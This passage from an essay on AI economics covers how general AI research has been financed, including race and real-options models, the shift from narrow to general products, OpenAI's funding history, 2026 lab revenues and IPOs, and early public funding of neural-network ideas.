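So far the argument has been about what happens inside one company. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled several teams racing for AGI, and asked what would happen if they could also win something less. They used an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research and only the winner gets the prize. In the basic version with two teams, a team's chance of winning is

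a × x / (b + x + y)

Here x is the team's research effort and y is its rival's. The number a is the highest chance of success the team could reach, given its technology and skill, and b measures how hard the research is. The prize is worth 1, and each unit of effort costs c.

Naudé and Dimitri assumed that teams care about winning rather than profit, as long as they don't expect to lose money. A team with no rival therefore keeps adding effort until its expected profit is zero, at effort x = a/c − b. If a is 0.5, b is 1 and c is 0.3, the team puts in 0.67 units of effort and has a 20% chance of reaching AGI. Its expected winnings are 0.2, the same as its spending.

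A rival that is just as skilled but pays 0.35 for each unit of effort would stay out. With the first team already at 0.67, even the rival's first bit of effort would bring in an expected 0.30 per unit, which is less than it costs. In general, only the team with the highest a/c − b enters, or several teams if they tie. Naudé and Dimitri concluded that there would never be many serious competitors, and guessed that there were about half a dozen at the time.

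The result depends on the leader's determination to win. If the leader maximised profit instead, it would do less research and leave room for the rival. With the numbers above, both teams would enter but together make only 0.43 units of effort, with a 15% chance that either reached AGI. In this example, having more competitors goes with a lower chance of success.

Naudé and Dimitri then added an intermediate prize for a team that falls short of AGI but still makes a product it can sell. Suppose this product is worth 0.4, and the team's chance of ending up with it instead of AGI can't exceed 50%, however much effort the team makes. The table shows the results for the single team in the first example.

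| | AGI is the only prize | AGI or an intermediate product |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Chance of AGI | 20% | 29% |
| Chance of the intermediate product only | none | 29% |
| Chance of getting nothing | 80% | 43% |

The prospect of a consolation prize doubles the team's effort and raises its chance of reaching AGI by almost half. Naudé and Dimitri's formula would put that chance at 40%, which is too high because it also counts part of the chance of getting only the lesser product. A single team that maximised profit, instead of caring only about winning, would do less research with or without the prize, but the prospect of the prize would still raise its chance of AGI from 11% to 17%.

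This is the clearest case for profitable intermediate products. A company will take on more of a risky project if failure still leaves it with something to sell. The authors worried about careless development of AGI, so they saw the higher chance of success as a reason for closer public control. They suggested that governments could influence what the teams build by offering intermediate prizes through their own purchasing. They also proposed a tax on unsafe AGI. In the first example, a 40% tax on the AGI prize would stop research altogether.

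The model assumes that the same research produces both AGI and the lesser product. Voss and Goertzel disputed this. If half of the 1.33 units of effort went on hand-coding for customers, 0.67 units would be left for AGI, no more than before the product existed, and the chance of AGI would fall back to 20%. The contest shows that an intermediate product can speed up general AI when the two share research, but it can't show how much they share.

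### When should a company start selling?

Gries and Naudé used a real-options model to study how long a single company should do research before it launches anything. This kind of model puts a value on being able to decide later, when more is known. In the model, the company spends a constant amount on research each year. The profit it could earn by launching today rises suddenly after a breakthrough and falls suddenly after a setback, such as strict new regulation or the discovery that a method is a dead end. The company can't predict these changes. At any moment it can launch what it has, continue with research or give up.

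The company shouldn't launch as soon as the expected profits would cover the cost of the research, because launching gives up the chance of a better system. Suppose research costs $1 billion a year for ten years. At 5% interest, the total comes to about $13 billion, which a profit of about $650 million a year would repay, leaving aside any jumps after the launch. Under some assumptions about the jumps, the value of waiting could double the required profit, in which case the company should wait until it expects $1.3 billion a year.

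In this model, the company can launch only once, and its valuable option is to wait. Launching an early product gives up that option rather than keeping open the later choice of building AGI. When a prototype looks very profitable, the company launches it sooner and does less research, even if the prototype is imperfect or carries safety risks. An early product can therefore cut general research short without making that research any narrower.

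A single launch describes a new drug reasonably well, but not a language model. A company that releases a new version every few months gives up much less with each launch. It can sell its current system and use the income to develop the next. If sales had paid for half of the research in the example, the company would have had only about $6.5 billion left to recover after ten years.

Gries and Naudé concluded that AGI would take too long and cost too much for most private entrepreneurs. They expected it to come, if at all, from a government or a very large company such as Google or Alibaba. They did not estimate the cost, so this is more a judgement than a result of the model. The judgement was partly right, since OpenAI was much younger and smaller than the companies they named but, as Goertzel points out, had a substantial investment from Microsoft.

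### Games and translation

Game-playing programs fit McCarthy's fears quite well. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, did not grow into a general system. Neither did AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading professional at the board game Go in 2016. Forbus, writing for the OECD, reports that a person would need about 6,800 years to see as many games of Go as AlphaGo did in training. A human assistant doesn't need even hundreds of examples to learn a routine office task.

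Yet one of AlphaGo's training methods, reinforcement learning, proved useful well beyond Go, although AlphaGo itself did not. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, gets a score for the result and adjusts. AI companies later used it to make language models much better at mathematics and programming. Go programs brought in little income, though, and selling them was never going to pay for general AI.

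Companies sold narrow translation products long before general language models existed. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and tested it mainly on translation. This is probably the best example of work on a narrow task leading towards general AI. But the general models that followed were built from the published design, which anyone could use, rather than by upgrading a translation service.

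Those general models then took over translation itself. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) cites two summary reports from WMT, a yearly conference that runs a competition for translation systems. The 2023 report was subtitled "LLMs are here but not quite there yet", and the 2024 report was subtitled "The LLM era is here but MT is not solved yet", where LLMs are large language models and MT is machine translation. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organisers gave language models plain instructions, with no examples, and ranked them alongside purpose-built systems. They warned that the plain instructions could disadvantage models tuned to particular translation instructions.

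By 2026 the change was almost complete, according to Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026). In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), Wu, Troshin and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam describe entering all 23 of that year's translation directions. They had a language model write and refine several translations of each passage, then had language models compare these in pairs and vote for the best.

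Language models learned to translate partly by accident. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) discusses the leading explanation, that the huge collections of training text happen to include passages in two languages. A company training a general model therefore got a translator without setting out to build one. This is the opposite of the prediction in the driverless-car argument.

Developers still build specialised translation systems, but they now start from general models. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, a small Google model scored 73.6 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, and 19% of its translations contained invented content. After further training on 20,000 selected examples, it scored 83.4, and under 1% of its translations contained invented content. *NiuTrans.LMT* (2025) reports that its language models specialised for translation scored about three to six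 COMET points higher than some general multilingual models. Cohere's translator went through five stages of further training, the first of which partly covered following instructions unrelated to translation.

So specialisation is still profitable, particularly for small models that are cheap to run. But in Voss's day, a company had to choose between building a narrow system and a general one. A translation company can now start with a general model that someone else paid for and then specialise it, much as in the invented example where each extra task cost $10,000.

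### Coding and chat

Coding tools also began with a language model. Codex, a narrower descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on computer code, powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. DeepMind's AlphaCode took another approach, generating up to a million candidate programs for a contest problem and using a hand-designed procedure to pick ten to submit.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) offers an unusually direct comparison of specialised and general systems. OpenAI had trained a general model, o1, with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, it built a specialised version called o1-ioi, which had extra training on programming and used a strategy designed by people. Under this strategy, OpenAI split each problem into parts,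 generated 10,000 programs for each part, grouped programs that behaved alike on test inputs and ranked the groups to choose 50 submissions. It then tried a newer general model, o3, on the same problems.

| System | Specialised for contests? | Rating on Codeforces, a contest website | Better than | Olympiad points, with 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 808 | 11% of competitors | not reported |
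| o1 | No | 1673 | 89% | not reported |
| o1-ioi | Yes | 2214 | 98% | 213 |
| o3 | No | 2724 | 99.8% | 395.64 |

Specialisation helped a lot, as the gap between o1 and o1-ioi shows. But o3, the next general model, did better still without the hand-designed strategy and passed the gold-medal mark of about 360 points. OpenAI simply generated 1,024 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had done the most computing. When it was hard to tell whether an answer was right, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple and compared its results with those of the first. People had designed similar checks for o1-ioi, but o3 had learned to do this by itself.

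The comparison isn't entirely fair to specialisation, because o3 had more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi and OpenAI tested o3 after the contest. A specialised version of o3 might well have beaten the general one. But the comparison does show that if a company spends heavily on hand-made specialisation, the next general model may make that work obsolete. o3 was also better at ordinary software work, beating o1 by 22.8 percentage points on a test made of real faults in software projects, again with no specialised strategy.

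Builders of contest systems have still kept specialising. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a language model trained specifically for contests, which beat the highest human score at the 2026 olympiad. Its makers first developed their methods in a more general programming system and built the narrow system last, as happened in translation.

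OpenAI trained o1 to use outside tools, especially for writing and running code, so a general program now uses specialised ones much as Nilsson expected. He could hardly have foreseen that it would also write some of them. But the market for specialised programs was not bound to produce the general program that uses them.

Chat assistants are the clearest case of a general model becoming the product. Goertzel describes systems such as ChatGPT as interfaces built on large language models, which made it easier to use the models' strengths and work around their weaknesses. Many of the jobs people give a chat assistant, such as drafting letters or explaining a spreadsheet formula, had previously supported separate narrow programs, but developers did not need to combine those programs to make the assistant.

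Goertzel himself doubts that this counts as general AI. In 2023 he argued that language models were still narrow, and that people failed to notice because the models had learned such a wide range of tasks from the internet. He thought that improving them further was not a practical way to reach human-level AGI, though they might be one component of it. He also listed limited multi-step reasoning among their weaknesses, but later models can reason through long problems. In 2026 they proved mathematical results that nobody had written down before, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their range is limited to what was already on the internet.

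Goertzel's broader forecast is harder to judge. He required a system to match people in every major aspect of intelligence, so a weakness in one area, such as forming lasting memories, would be enough for it to fall short. The core AGI hypothesis is also partly supported. Today's general systems came from training on an enormous variety of text, not from companies gradually extending a fraud detector or an automated phone line. Goertzel would have predicted roughly this, even if he rejects the result.

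The history of these four fields supports those who said that narrow products don't grow into general AI, but it gives less support to their expectation that commerce would keep AI narrow. When a company sells access to a general model, the same model earns income and gives later systems a technical base. Better reasoning helps both the customer who wants working software and the researcher who wants a more general system, so the company doesn't need Voss's second laboratory. This is close to the case in which Naudé and Dimitri's intermediate prize works best, because most of the effort counts towards both goals.

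Some of the old pressure remains. A lab can still spend its researchers' time on the habits and formats that one large customer wants, and it has less reason to work on a weakness that customers don't notice. But a general model first had to become good enough to sell, and until then, by Voss's reckoning, building one didn't make commercial sense. Someone had to fund those years of work with little product income from it and without knowing when that would change.

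## Why did private investors first avoid general AI and then pay for it?

The six investors on the 2018 Prague panel wanted to make a profit within ten years at most, so they would not invest in general AI. Marian Gazdik of Startup Grind Europe said that investors pay only when they can see an end to the work, and in AI the end was very far away. Futurism reports that Jakub Kotowski of MSD Global Software Engineering thought even companies the size of Google and IBM would find the wait too long.

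Gazdik gave another reason, that "investors are like sheep". They put money where others already have and wait for somebody else to make the first big move. The panel thought governments should move first because they have no shareholders to repay by a deadline, but nobody on it could say how. The closest they came to a plan was saying that governments, companies and academics should "play to their strengths". Some panelists also suggested that governments give the money to private managers like themselves, who would stand to gain.

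Gazdik's remark about sheep doesn't support the panel's conclusion very well. If investors are waiting for somebody to go first, a rich donor or a company with spare profits could do that instead of a government. When the panel met, donors and at least one such company were already paying for general AI, and within a year Microsoft had made a very large investment in it.

### Google's money and donors' money

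In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, which was openly trying to build general AI. The purchase already weakened Kotowski's claim about large companies. DeepMind no longer had to find patient investors, because Google could fund it from advertising profits and lend it computers. In July 2017 OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips on which most laboratories train neural networks. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, estimated that month that Google Brain, another of Google's AI laboratories, had about 100,000. He wrote that DeepMind had rented 5,000 of them for AlphaGo.

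Sutskever was guessing at his rivals' figures in an email that argued for more money. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* while Musk, an early donor, was suing it, so it presumably chose messages that helped its case. The messages are still useful evidence of what people trying to pay for AGI thought at the time.

OpenAI began in late 2015 as a nonprofit. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), co-founders Greg Brockman and Sam Altman planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought that would sound hopeless and wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment, but the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from everyone else.

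This might have been enough if progress had depended mainly on clever people. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI lacked key ideas and that large computer clusters mattered less. By June 2017 he was writing that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. He explained that extra chips had once only let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, which wasn't a great advantage, so a university could compete with Google. Then several groups learned to link hundreds of chips together, and a laboratory could run a single experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest useful cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger.

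He wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, which he thought would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. He also thought AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware. That estimate now looks very low, but it was far more than the donors had given. OpenAI's founders concluded in 2017 that they needed billions of dollars a year, and that a charity couldn't raise that much.

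### From donations to investment

OpenAI's founders considered some odd ways of raising money, including selling cryptocurrency. They also thought the company might eventually need the state. In July 2017 Brockman proposed that OpenAI be a nonprofit until the end of the year, a company from 2018, and then a "government project" at a date he marked with two question marks.

In early 2018 Musk forwarded a proposal to attach OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow". The plan was for Tesla to have a working self-driving system in two or three years, sell a great many cars and spend the income on general AI. The proposal's writer saw no other way to match Google's funding within a decade. Voss had used a similar approach on a small scale, paying for general research with income from automated phone lines. OpenAI's staff didn't want to work at Tesla, and Musk left. Without joining Tesla,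 OpenAI reached revenue of $10 billion a quarter by 2026.

In January 2018, Brockman gave Musk a more promising report on fundraising. He said that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that these people had some appetite for donating to OpenAI and a "very large appetite" for investing in it. So general AI had willing private investors before the Prague panel met. They were probably no more patient than the panellists, but they thought the goal was closer.

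In March 2019, OpenAI announced a profit-making arm, OpenAI LP, that private investors could put money into. It would employ most of OpenAI's staff under the nonprofit's control (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI said it created the arm because the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, so it would have to spend billions on cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

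OpenAI intended to work only on new technology, with no product to offer investors, and hoped to decide how to make a return once it had built safe AGI. This was roughly the investment that the Prague panel said nobody would make. Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, invested anyway, as did the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, an entrepreneur who sat on the nonprofit's board.

The cap shows how optimistic an investor had to be. An investor who wants 15% a year needs each dollar to become about four dollars in ten years. A 4% chance that OpenAI would pay the full hundredfold by then would be enough, even if every other outcome paid nothing. It would have been quite reasonable in 2018 to think the chance was lower. If the panel thought so, it disagreed with OpenAI's backers about how likely AGI was, and both could have had the same ten-year deadline.

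A few venture investors could not supply billions of dollars. In October 2019 Altman said OpenAI would probably "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised". Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised* (2019) compared this with the $4.6 billion a year raised by United Way, a large American charity.

Microsoft had by then agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Co-founder Bill Gates warned chief executive Satya Nadella that he would lose the money. But Microsoft wasn't relying on AGI alone to earn it back. Microsoft (2019) described a partnership to extend what its cloud business, Azure, could do with large AI systems. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and the two companies would develop new supercomputing technology together.

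Microsoft also became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling whatever OpenAI invented on the way to AGI. OpenAI (2019) explained in July that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It would instead license its technology, so that Microsoft could do the commercial work while OpenAI continued its research. In Naudé and Dimitri's terms, Microsoft had bought a chance at the AGI prize and a much better chance at several intermediate prizes. Microsoft was also the kind of company that Nelson had thought best placed to pay for basic research, because it sold so many products that one of them could probably use the results.

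### Why bigger models became a safer bet

OpenAI's founders believed that larger experiments would give better results. Scaling laws, which are regularities linking a model's size, its training data and its compute to its performance, made that belief more exact. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many different sizes and measured how badly each one predicted text it had not seen. The measure of error is the loss. It fell along a smooth curve as they added compute, roughly according to

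L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the compute used for training, and C₀ is a constant the researchers estimated from their experiments. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. Similar formulas relate the loss to the size of the model and the amount of data, but each holds only if there is enough of the other. Some of these trends continued over a ten-millionfold range.

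With a curve like this, a laboratory can train a few small models, extend the line and estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

Such predictions are worth a lot of money. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and has a one in ten chance of producing a model that earns the company $6 billion. On average the run brings in $600 million, so the company should not do it. Now suppose that $10 million of small experiments could show beforehand whether the big run will succeed. Nine times out of ten, the company spends $10 million and stops. One time in ten, it goes ahead and makes a $5 billion profit on the big run. Its average profit, after paying for the experiments, is $490 million, although the method is no more likely to work than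 before.

Investors can learn less than this from real scaling laws. The laws predict a model's loss, and no customer pays for a lower loss. A lower loss usually comes with new abilities, but the laws don't predict which ones or what customers will pay for them. A company could therefore predict its next model's loss perfectly and still lose all the money it spent on the model. Returns also diminish, since each 11% reduction in loss costs ten times as much as the last.

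Scaling laws can't explain the first investments either, because Kaplan and colleagues published them about six months after Microsoft had agreed to invest. In 2019, OpenAI could show a looser pattern. Brockman listed an advance for every year since 2012, from recognising images to playing board games and writing text, and pointed out that all of them came from neural networks with increasing computing power. This was decent evidence that the method was general. Scaling laws mattered more for the later and much larger investments, when a single training run was expensive enough to ruin a company that guessed wrong.

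### The first sales

OpenAI released a product in 2020, eleven months after saying that doing so would change its focus. The product was an API, a service that let other companies' programs send text to GPT-3 and get text back (OpenAI, 2020). Customers could give it a new task by showing it a few examples. OpenAI said it wanted the income to help pay for research, and that the API had sharpened its focus on general-purpose technology.

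The company's two statements are compatible. In 2019 "a product" probably meant something built for a particular market, with the hand-made specialisation that Voss had complained about. The API sold access to the general model, and customers did most of the specialising. Reddit and the study site Quizlet were among the first to try it. According to OpenAI (2020), the API had attracted tens of thousands of applications by September, when the company also announced that Microsoft had licensed GPT-3 for its own products.

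These sales shortened the wait that had put off the Prague panel. Investors no longer had to ask when AGI would arrive or how anyone would charge for it, as long as they believed that next year's model would sell better than this year's. The hypothetical project described earlier would be worth four times as much to a company that wanted 15% a year if its income came in five years instead of fifteen. By the time OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft had invested $13 billion in it and held a stake worth about $135 billion on paper. Private money arrived without investors becoming more patient, because they could make their profit within the old ten-year limit whether or not anybody had built AGI.

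### How much money there is now

American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual report on the field. At that rate, investors put in as much as Microsoft's original $1 billion about every 31 hours. The worldwide total was $344.7 billion, more than double the year before. These figures cover all AI, including narrow products unrelated to AGI, so they overstate investment in general AI.

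China's private investment in AI was only $12.4 billion, but that figure leaves out government money. Lynch points out that the government also invests through state "guidance funds", which put an estimated $912 billion into various industries, including AI, between 2000 and 2023. Nobody seems to know how much of that went to AI.

Sales have grown quickly too. Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and both were growing by roughly 50% a quarter, according to Pejic (2026) in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*. At that quarter's rate, their combined $27 billion would be $108 billion a year. OpenAI prefers to quote annualised revenue, which is partly a projection. The company calculates it from its current subscriptions and an estimate of how much customers will use its products over a year, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI's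 Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

Pejic says OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, although the two companies keep their accounts differently. Landymore puts OpenAI's loss at $13.5 billion, which would make Anthropic's about $560 million.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17bn | $10bn |
| Operating loss | about $0.56bn | $13.5bn |
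| Loss per dollar of revenue | about 3 cents | $1.35 |

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, went public in November 2026 in the largest stock-market debut ever. The offering raised $81 billion, or $107 billion including a private share sale, and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. That was about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so buyers were mostly paying for future growth. OpenAI confirmed in June that it had filed confidentially to go public, but it had not listed by early December.

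Much of the money goes on data centres. By April 2026, AI data centres could draw 29.6 gigawatts of power, according to Lynch's summary, about as much as New York State uses at its peak. By late 2025, OpenAI had committed to spending an estimated $1 trillion on computing infrastructure, while its annualised revenue was a little over $13 billion. Sutskever's guess for the total cost of the hardware needed for AGI was $10 billion, 1% of OpenAI's commitment.

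### Labs with nothing to sell

Some investors are again paying for general AI without a product, as OpenAI's first investors did, but in much larger amounts. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later. Its only goal is to directly build an AI system that can do everything people can do without threatening them. *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, describes its funding. SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion the next spring. It had raised $7 billion in all when the chipmaker Nvidia invested in July 2026. Neither company disclosed the size of Nvidia's investment, but several newspapers put the amount at $5 billion. LinkedIn listed 33 people working at SSI.

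Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, notes that SSI had no product or revenue but was valued at $32 billion. SSI said it would use Nvidia's investment to increase its compute tenfold in a year because its research had become "worth scaling". In August, Globes reported in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) that a first product might be close.

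Sutskever thinks general AI has lost part of what made it easy to finance. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese site 机器之心, recounts an interview in which he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said AI was returning to an age of research. He said more data and compute would still help but doubted they would transform the field again, and he thought models generalise far worse than people do. If he is right, SSI's backers are paying for research whose results they can't predict from a scaling curve, which is much closer to what the Prague panel refused to fund.

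So a laboratory doesn't need an intermediate product to raise its first few billion dollars, though its investors may have one. Nvidia sells chips, so it can gain from a laboratory that buys them long before the laboratory has any customers. SSI had previously relied mainly on chips made by Google. Nvidia made a similar deal in March 2026 with Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, according to the Chinese site IT之家 in *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026). Thinking Machines released its first model in July, trained on Nvidia's hardware.

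Investors can also sell their shares to other investors. SSI's valuation rose from $5 billion to $32 billion in about seven months, so its first backers had made roughly six times their money on paper before the company had published anything. If enough investors follow the crowd, early backers can profit well before AGI arrives. The Prague panel assumed that waiting for a profit meant waiting for AGI.

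SSI is limited evidence for two reasons. Its backers had already seen OpenAI and Anthropic sell general models, so they knew a market existed, which OpenAI's backers in 2019 did not. Also, $7 billion is a small sum for a frontier lab. It would have covered about seven weeks of OpenAI's operating losses in the third quarter of 2026. For now it seems that a famous scientist can raise money for years of research by promising future results, but that training and running the largest models requires either sales or a parent company like Google.

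### Was it profit that made the first move?

Someone who doubts that business incentives are enough could point out that donors paid for OpenAI's first years and that its founders talked more about the future of humanity than about returns. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that they should try their best to remain a nonprofit and called the "moral high ground" their biggest tool. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, the nonprofit still controls OpenAI, which is now a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose goes beyond profit.

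The donations to OpenAI are a good objection to the claim that business incentives alone can produce general AI. Donors gave about $135 million, which paid for about three years of research with nothing to sell, and without it there would have been no OpenAI for Microsoft to invest in. But motives were mixed even then. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. Brockman also reported that when people left OpenAI, it was almost always over pay, and one purpose of the profit-making arm was to offer staff shares. Microsoft's first investment was more than seven times the donors' total.

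An investor's expectation of profit also depends on beliefs about how likely AGI is and how soon it might come, and the founders supplied very optimistic estimates. Some were wrong, such as Sutskever's 2017 expectation that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. But when Brockman found people who shared his beliefs, they were keener to invest than to donate.

It is harder to say what would have happened without the donors. Google already owned DeepMind and had far more chips than OpenAI, so private research on general AI would have continued. Google might have been slower to sell the results, though. Arrow's argument about monopolists applies quite well to a company whose profits came from search advertising, because a program that answers questions directly could replace some of those profits. The donors may well have started the race sooner by creating a competitor with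 no existing business to protect, but I think it goes too far to say they made AGI possible. Their role shows that something besides profit helped, but because they were private, it doesn't show that government funding was necessary.

### Could the money stop?

Investors who fund AI companies because other investors do can also pull out together. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for, according to Landymore. It was having trouble completing a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target. If operating losses continued at the third-quarter rate, $20 billion would cover them for about four and a half months, or somewhat longer if part of the loss is shares given to staff rather than cash.

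Pejic thinks OpenAI has two bad options. If it lists its shares, the market will probably value it well below the $1.25 trillion valuation it has been seeking from private investors, which would bring in less cash and damage its reputation. If it doesn't list, it has to keep finding private money while its rival, Anthropic, can sell shares to the public. Anthropic had hoped for a valuation nearer $2 trillion, but The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* describes its executives reassuring large investors after growth slowed in the third quarter.

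A loss of confidence would hurt OpenAI far more than Anthropic, whose revenue nearly covers its costs. It would hurt Google least, because Google makes its own chips, runs its own cloud and can pay for research with income from its other businesses. A crash would therefore be more likely to slow general AI down and leave fewer companies working on it than to end private work on it. In the 1980s, by contrast, many expert-system companies disappeared when customers lost interest, because they had little else to sell.

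Private money would not be enough if it ran out before anyone solved the problems that Sutskever thinks remain. Companies short of cash usually cut research that might matter in ten years to protect what sells now. Governments have done this too, as McCarthy found when DARPA began asking for short-term military uses in the 1970s. Public money therefore protects long-term research only if it continues after the people voting for it lose enthusiasm.

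## Who paid for the ideas behind today's AI?

The companies now spending billions on general AI started with ideas that others had paid for, some as long ago as the 1950s. Most of those payments are on record, but it is much harder to know what would have happened without them. If a government had not paid for an idea, a company or a charity might have done so a year later. The payments alone therefore don't show that AI needed public money, though supporters of joint funding often conclude that it did.

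### A private start and public growth

The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) is a history of American government support for computing. The Council, which advises the US government, concluded that the concept of AI came from the private sector, but that the field's growth depended largely on public money, most of it from the Department of Defense.

Claude Shannon wrote two early papers on computer chess at Bell Labs in 1950, and three years later he arranged for John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky to work there. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, mainly for the academics' summer salaries. Companies paid their own staff, and the government paid nothing. IBM welcomed McCarthy to its laboratories afterwards and seemed likely to pursue AI, but it soon lost interest. An internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support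 for AI, although IBM's work on chess and checkers continued.

By then the armed forces were paying for AI elsewhere. The Air Force funded nearly all the work on the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic and that many people consider the first successful AI program. At MIT in 1957, a military-funded laboratory verbally agreed to give McCarthy and Minsky "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch" in return for supervising some graduate students.

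Starting in 1962, DARPA turned these small projects into a large field. One computing project at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives. For ten to fifteen years, researchers at the leading centres could work largely without thinking about applications, the kind of research Arrow expected companies to neglect. DARPA remained the main American funder of AI into the 1990s. In 1988 federal agencies spent $86 million on basic AI research, 59% of it from the Department of Defense.

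The Council relied partly on interviews with the leaders of AI research centres, the most important of which DARPA had funded. It also wrote before neural networks became dominant in the field. Most of the achievements it credits to DARPA belong to symbolic AI, in which people write explicit rules for a program to reason with. Language models came from work on neural networks. The total that governments spent on AI is therefore a poor guide to how much they contributed to the ideas now in use.

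### Eleven contributions and their funders

The table lists eleven contributions to today's AI. A company counts as the funder if it employed the researchers. A dash means the funder is unconfirmed.

| Contribution | What it is | Authors' employer | Funder | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, 1957 | A machine that learned to sort simple images by adjusting the strength of its connections | Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory | US Navy and Air Force | Public |
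| Reinforcement learning, 1980s | Learning by trial and error from a score | University of Massachusetts, among others | — | — |
| Backpropagation, 1985 | A way to find how much each connection in a layered network adds to its error | University of California, San Diego, and Carnegie Mellon | US Navy and the System Development Foundation | Mixed |
| Convolutional networks, 1989 | Networks that look for the same small patterns all over an image | AT&T Bell Labs | AT&T | Corporate |
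| Long short-term memory, 1997 | A network that can hold information over long sequences | Technical University of Munich and IDSIA | — | — |
| Programmable graphics chips, 2007 | Video-game chips that can also do other calculations, such as training networks | Nvidia | Nvidia | Corporate |
| ImageNet, 2009 | Millions of labelled photographs for training and testing image recognition | Princeton University | — | — |
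| AlexNet, 2012 | A convolutional network that recognised ImageNet photographs far better than its rivals | University of Toronto | — | — |
| Attention, 2014 | A way for a network to pick out the parts of a text that matter most for the next word | University of Montreal, among others | — | — |
| Transformer, 2017 | A network design built on attention that can process a whole passage at once | Google | Google | Corporate |
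| Training from human preferences, 2017 | People pick the better of two outputs, and the system learns to produce what they prefer | OpenAI and DeepMind | OpenAI's donors and Google | Mixed |

The military paid for the early neural-network research. The Office of Naval Research and the Rome Air Development Center sponsored the first perceptron machine, according to SNAC's archive entry *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, Inc. MARK I Perceptron press conference records, 1960*. The machine's inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, also ran a broader research programme on intelligent systems. A Cornell University report lists the Navy as that programme's main supporter, with some help from the National Science Foundation and, for one year, the National Institutes of Health.

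The Navy also helped to pay for backpropagation, the method that made it practical to train networks with several layers. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, describe how it works. The network produces an answer, and the method measures the error, E. It then works backwards from the last layer to the first, calculating how much E would change if each connection's strength, w, changed slightly. Finally it adjusts every connection by

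Δw = −ε × (∂E/∂w)

Here ∂E/∂w is the slope, which is how fast the error rises as the connection gets stronger, and ε is a small number that sets the step size. If the slope is 0.2 and ε is 0.1, the method lowers the connection's strength by 0.02. Repeating this many times gradually reduces the error.

In one test, the researchers gave a network 100 of the 104 facts about two small family trees, such as who was whose aunt, and it worked out the other four. No company would have paid for that as a product. The researchers thanked the Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation, a charity. The same team's earlier report, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985), shows that the Navy's share came from its Personnel and Training Research Programs.

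At AT&T's Bell Labs, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read handwritten digits. Its error rate was 1% when it was allowed to leave about 9% of the digits unread. This corporate contribution used a training method that the Navy had helped to fund, and its data came from zip codes supplied by a public agency, the US Postal Service.

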